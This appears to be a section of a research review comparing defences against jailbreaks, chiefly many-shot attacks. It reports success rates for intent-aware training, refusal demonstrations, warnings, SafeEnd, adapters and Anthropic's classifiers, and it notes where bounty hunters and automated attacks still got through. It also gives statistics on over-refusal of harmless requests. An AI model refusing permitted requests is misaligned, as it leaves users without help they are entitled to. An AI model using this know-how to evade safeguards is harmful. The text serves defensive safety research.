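The training described so far aims to preserve a model's refusal. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) instead try to help the model recognise harmful intent. They fine-tune it to write a short statement of what the user wants before it answers.

The training set is small, with 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless requests in the same format. For each harmful request, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, received the disguised and plain versions, explained how the disguise concealed the plain request, and then wrote a safe answer. The harmless requests were included because a model that analysed intent only in suspicious requests might treat any such analysis as a sign of danger. For the same reason, the analyses do not label requests as safe or harmful.

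The team tested the result on 100 harmful requests, counting an attack as successful only if GPT-4.1 gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score. These are the success rates for an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request:

| Model | No defence | Prompt asking for the intent | Intent-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
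| GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to state the intent of a request helped much less than training did, apparently because the model often misread the request. The trained models were still far from safe. An attack allowed up to 200 attempts succeeded against the trained Qwen model on 49% of the requests, down from 99%.

Yeo and colleagues did not test few-shot attacks because these succeeded less than half the time even without a defence, so there is no direct evidence that intent-aware training helps against demonstrations. It would probably help most against scattered requests like those of Fu and colleagues, where more reasoning made models much better at recognising harm. An ordinary many-shot attack ends with an openly harmful question, so having the model state the question's purpose might add little. But writing that statement puts the model's own text between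 the demonstrations and the answer, which could weaken the demonstrations' influence.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still add demonstrations of refusal to its prompt. This method, called in-context defence, rests on the theory that examples can strengthen a behaviour as well as weaken it. Anil and colleagues placed 20 harmful questions, each with a real refusal from Claude 2.0, before the attack. Against 205 harmful demonstrations, this reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Some of that drop could be chance, since the test used at most 256 questions, but the effect was also small for attacks of other lengths.

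Wei and colleagues reported a larger effect on Vicuna, but their attack used ten harmful examples. A defender could add more refusals as attacks grow longer, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to keep adjusting a defence to the size of the attack.

A warning worked far better, cutting the success rate of the 205-demonstration attack to 2%. The team put a paragraph before the user's prompt and a brief reminder after it. The warning said that the question might be harmless or might be an attempt to trick the model, and that the model should judge the intent carefully and was free to refuse.

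The reminder at the end probably produced much of the defence's effect. The padding tests in *Constitutional adapters* showed that an opening safety instruction fails in long prompts, and a long series of harmful demonstrations would also separate an opening warning from the final question. Anil and colleagues tested the warning and the reminder only together, so this is an inference.

Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations might help defend a model, since they lowered compliance in two of their four models. Such demonstrations would at least be less likely than refusals to make a model too cautious. But they did not help the other two models, so a developer would have to test the method on each model, and again after further training.

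### One refusal after the request

SafeEnd, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, also uses a demonstration of refusal, but places a single fixed example after the user's final request. In the film case, the service would follow the question about the thriller with an exchange in which the assistant declines to reveal some other ending. The attacker cannot put anything after this exchange, because the service adds it last.

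Its position made an enormous difference. These are the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking against Llama-3.1-8B:

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

In-context defence with ten refusals lowered the HarmBench rate to 55.0%, hardly better than one refusal at the start. Two published methods that fine-tune models on multi-turn safety conversations lowered it to 28.0% and 25.0%. SafeEnd also reduced the rates against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro from about 10% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

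Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal reverses the drift that harmful demonstrations cause in the model's representation of the harmful request. That cannot be right for a model that reads from left to right, because the activity at each token depends only on that token and those before it. Text placed after the request therefore cannot change how the model represented it. Their formula also adds the two shifts together, which doesn't explain why the position of the refusal would matter.

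The effect must therefore arise later, while the model processes the added example or begins its answer. The start of the answer is a likely place, because earlier research found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, according to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026). A refusal immediately before the answer could make the model more likely to begin with another refusal, much as GPT-3 tended to repeat the last label in its prompt. Recording the model's activity where the answer starts, with and without the added example, would test this directly.

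The added exchange does not seem to work simply by distracting the model from the user's question. Distraction would reduce harmful answers without making the model any better at refusing, but it should also make answers to harmless questions much worse, and Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%.

It is unclear how much SafeEnd helped Qwen2.5-7B, because the paper gives the model's undefended attack success rate with 32 demonstrations as 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another. With SafeEnd, the rate was at most 3.5%. If the lower baseline is correct, the defence reduced the rate by about 18 percentage points instead of 36. Either reduction eliminates most of the attack's success, so the inconsistency affects confidence in the paper's reporting more than in the defence's effectiveness.

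Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd against two attacks that develop over a conversation, one of which chooses its messages in response to the model's replies. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of both to 0.0% on all four models and both benchmarks. With results this uniform, it is important to check that the model still answers harmless questions in similar conversations. Llama's score on MT-Bench, which uses harmless multi-turn conversations, fell only from 7.1 to 7.0. This is reassuring, but those conversations do not begin with suspicious material.

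Both attacks also predate SafeEnd, so neither takes account of its fixed, published example. The paper itself calls for tests with more adaptive adversaries.

### Acting throughout the prompt

If instructions lose influence as more text follows them, a defence could instead act at every token. *Constitutional adapters* does this with small add-ons to a model. The researchers trained one add-on on advice conversations and stories in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. They trained a second on similar texts about careful work and subtracted it from the first to remove the effects of writing style. Neither training set contained harmful requests or jailbreaks.

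On Qwen3.5-4B, the combined add-on raised the rate of successful defence against two multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points, and its protection did not decline as the prompt got longer. A provider could also adjust the add-on's strength during use, for instance by increasing it only in conversations that look suspicious.

The study tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not test many-shot jailbreaking, although resistance to distance is promising against that attack. In an earlier, similar attempt, Ackerman and Panickssery added fixed vectors to Llama's activations to help it tell its own words from the user's. The vectors either had no effect on the attack or disrupted normal use of the context along with it.

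### Classifiers around the model

Many-shot jailbreaking prompts are usually full of openly harmful text, which helps defenders detect them. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that the unaltered attack never succeeded against a system with an input classifier. Attacks whose examples look harmless are harder for a classifier to detect.

More determined attackers have tested Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace these with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model generates it, along with the preceding conversation. This design is well suited to detecting hidden intent, since the prompt and the answer can each look harmless alone.

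An exchange classifier of this kind takes a lot of compute to run on all traffic, so the final system starts with a linear probe, which computes a score from activity the main model has already produced. Only conversations with a high score, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

The team tested each system by rewarding people for finding jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a single jailbreak method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give.

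| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computation required is measured relative to the first-generation design. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody in the programme found a method that worked on all eight questions. The attackers could study each refusal and try again, which a test with a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow.

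The counts are too small to rank the systems precisely. At the exchange classifier's rate, we would expect 1.75 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If we treat attempts as independent, the chance of finding one or none is almost half at that rate and about 12% at the first-generation rate. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards changed between tests. It is safer to conclude that the final system kept its predecessors' protection at a small fraction of the cost than that it is several times more secure.

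A system that survives a bounty programme can still have weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts, using automated tools and considerable effort, found jailbreaks that worked across all the questions against the system with two classifiers in sequence.

These results cover a few extremely dangerous subjects, for which developers can write detailed rules about what to block. They don't include a success rate for attacks that use demonstrations, and they are little evidence of how well the defences would stop insults, bad financial advice or the imitation of a dictator. For such cases, the model's training and the prompt still have to provide most of the protection.

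### Over-refusal and lost ability

A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so a defence also has to be tested on harmless requests. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless questions, some of which sound dangerous. They compared SafeEnd with MUSE, the more protective of the two fine-tuning methods:

| Model and test | No defence | SafeEnd | MUSE |
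|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

On XSTest, SafeEnd added at most one refusal in 250 questions. It doubled Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on OKTest, but the rate remained low. MUSE tripled Llama's refusals on XSTest and also stopped fewer attacks than SafeEnd.

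Training can reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Ackerman and Panickssery found that their fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, while refusing harmful ones at least as often. Intent-aware training also reduced over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. When a user asked how to "smash" an exam, the trained model correctly interpreted this as asking how to do well, whereas models with other defences refused or interpreted it as a request to cheat. By contrast, the add-ons in *Constitutional adapters* raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points at their normal strength.

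The classifiers' refusal rates are much lower than these, but they come from ordinary use, where few requests resemble a dangerous one, while XSTest consists of deliberately difficult cases. The classifier figures are also hard to compare with each other. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but in their own measurements the first-generation design refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. A rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million requests, some of them presumably justified.

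Defences can also make a model worse at tasks it agrees to do. SafeEnd lowered Llama's average score on seven ability tests from 33.9 to 33.6, and MUSE lowered it to 32.1. Intent-aware training lowered Llama's score on a set of school science questions by 4.8 points but slightly improved Qwen's scores on mathematics and graduate-level science.

Prompt changes can also lower a model's accuracy. When Yeo and colleagues added demonstrations of refusal to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, its accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, fell by 27 points from 61.8%. A reminder to follow safety guidelines lowered it by 34 points. Neither change had much effect on accuracy on easier science or mathematics questions, so the model may have become reluctant to discuss advanced chemistry and biology. However, when Chen and colleagues tried in-context defence on GPT-4o, its accuracy on GPQA fell by only 1.5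 points.

Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning that cut many-shot success to 2% affects harmless requests, and left that to future work. The reminder that hurt GPT-4.1-mini was a different text on a different model, but it shows that developers should not assume a few cautionary sentences have no side effects.

### Delay and computing cost

Adding a short example causes little delay. With a prompt of 64 demonstrations on Llama-3.1-8B, SafeEnd took about 0.05 seconds longer and in-context defence with ten examples about 0.3. A filter that checks the prompt for unusual text added 0.9 seconds, and a method that writes and ranks five candidate answers added 7.5. The fine-tuning methods add no examples, filtering or ranking, but took four to six hours to train. Intent-aware training also delays every answer, because the model writes its statement of intent first.

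*Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the final system's 3.5% is a percentage of a similar added cost, the system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

### Legitimate prompts with many examples

Limiting the context window would stop very long attacks, but it would also prevent people from giving a model long documents or many worked examples. Such examples can be valuable, as Chung and colleagues found with geometry solutions. A defence that blocked learning from demonstrations in general would lose that benefit.

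After training a model on the attack, Anil and colleagues found that additional examples of harmless answers no longer made such answers more likely. This could mean that the model had stopped learning from examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that the model already knew what harmless answers looked like, so the examples added nothing. That may well be right, but their test could not distinguish between the two possibilities.

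Ackerman and Panickssery used a better test, in which the model had to label each digit of a binary string as odd or even without instructions, learning the rule only from up to 64 examples. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. In long ordinary conversations, however, judges preferred the original's replies, by 53% to 22% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, but the judges did not find its replies inappropriate. More varied conversations in the training data might restore the original style.

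SafeEnd has not had an equivalent test. Chen and colleagues measured long-context ability with questions about long documents, on which Llama lost less than half a point. Those documents contain no pattern for the model to continue, whereas a prompt full of worked solutions depends on one. SafeEnd would interrupt that pattern by placing a refusal after the last solution, where an example has the most influence.

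Some legitimate prompts resemble the attack. Forum moderators might give a model hundreds of correctly labelled abusive messages and ask it to label the next one. An input classifier that blocks prompts full of harmful text could block this one too. XSTest and OKTest would not reveal the problem, because they consist of short, separate questions.
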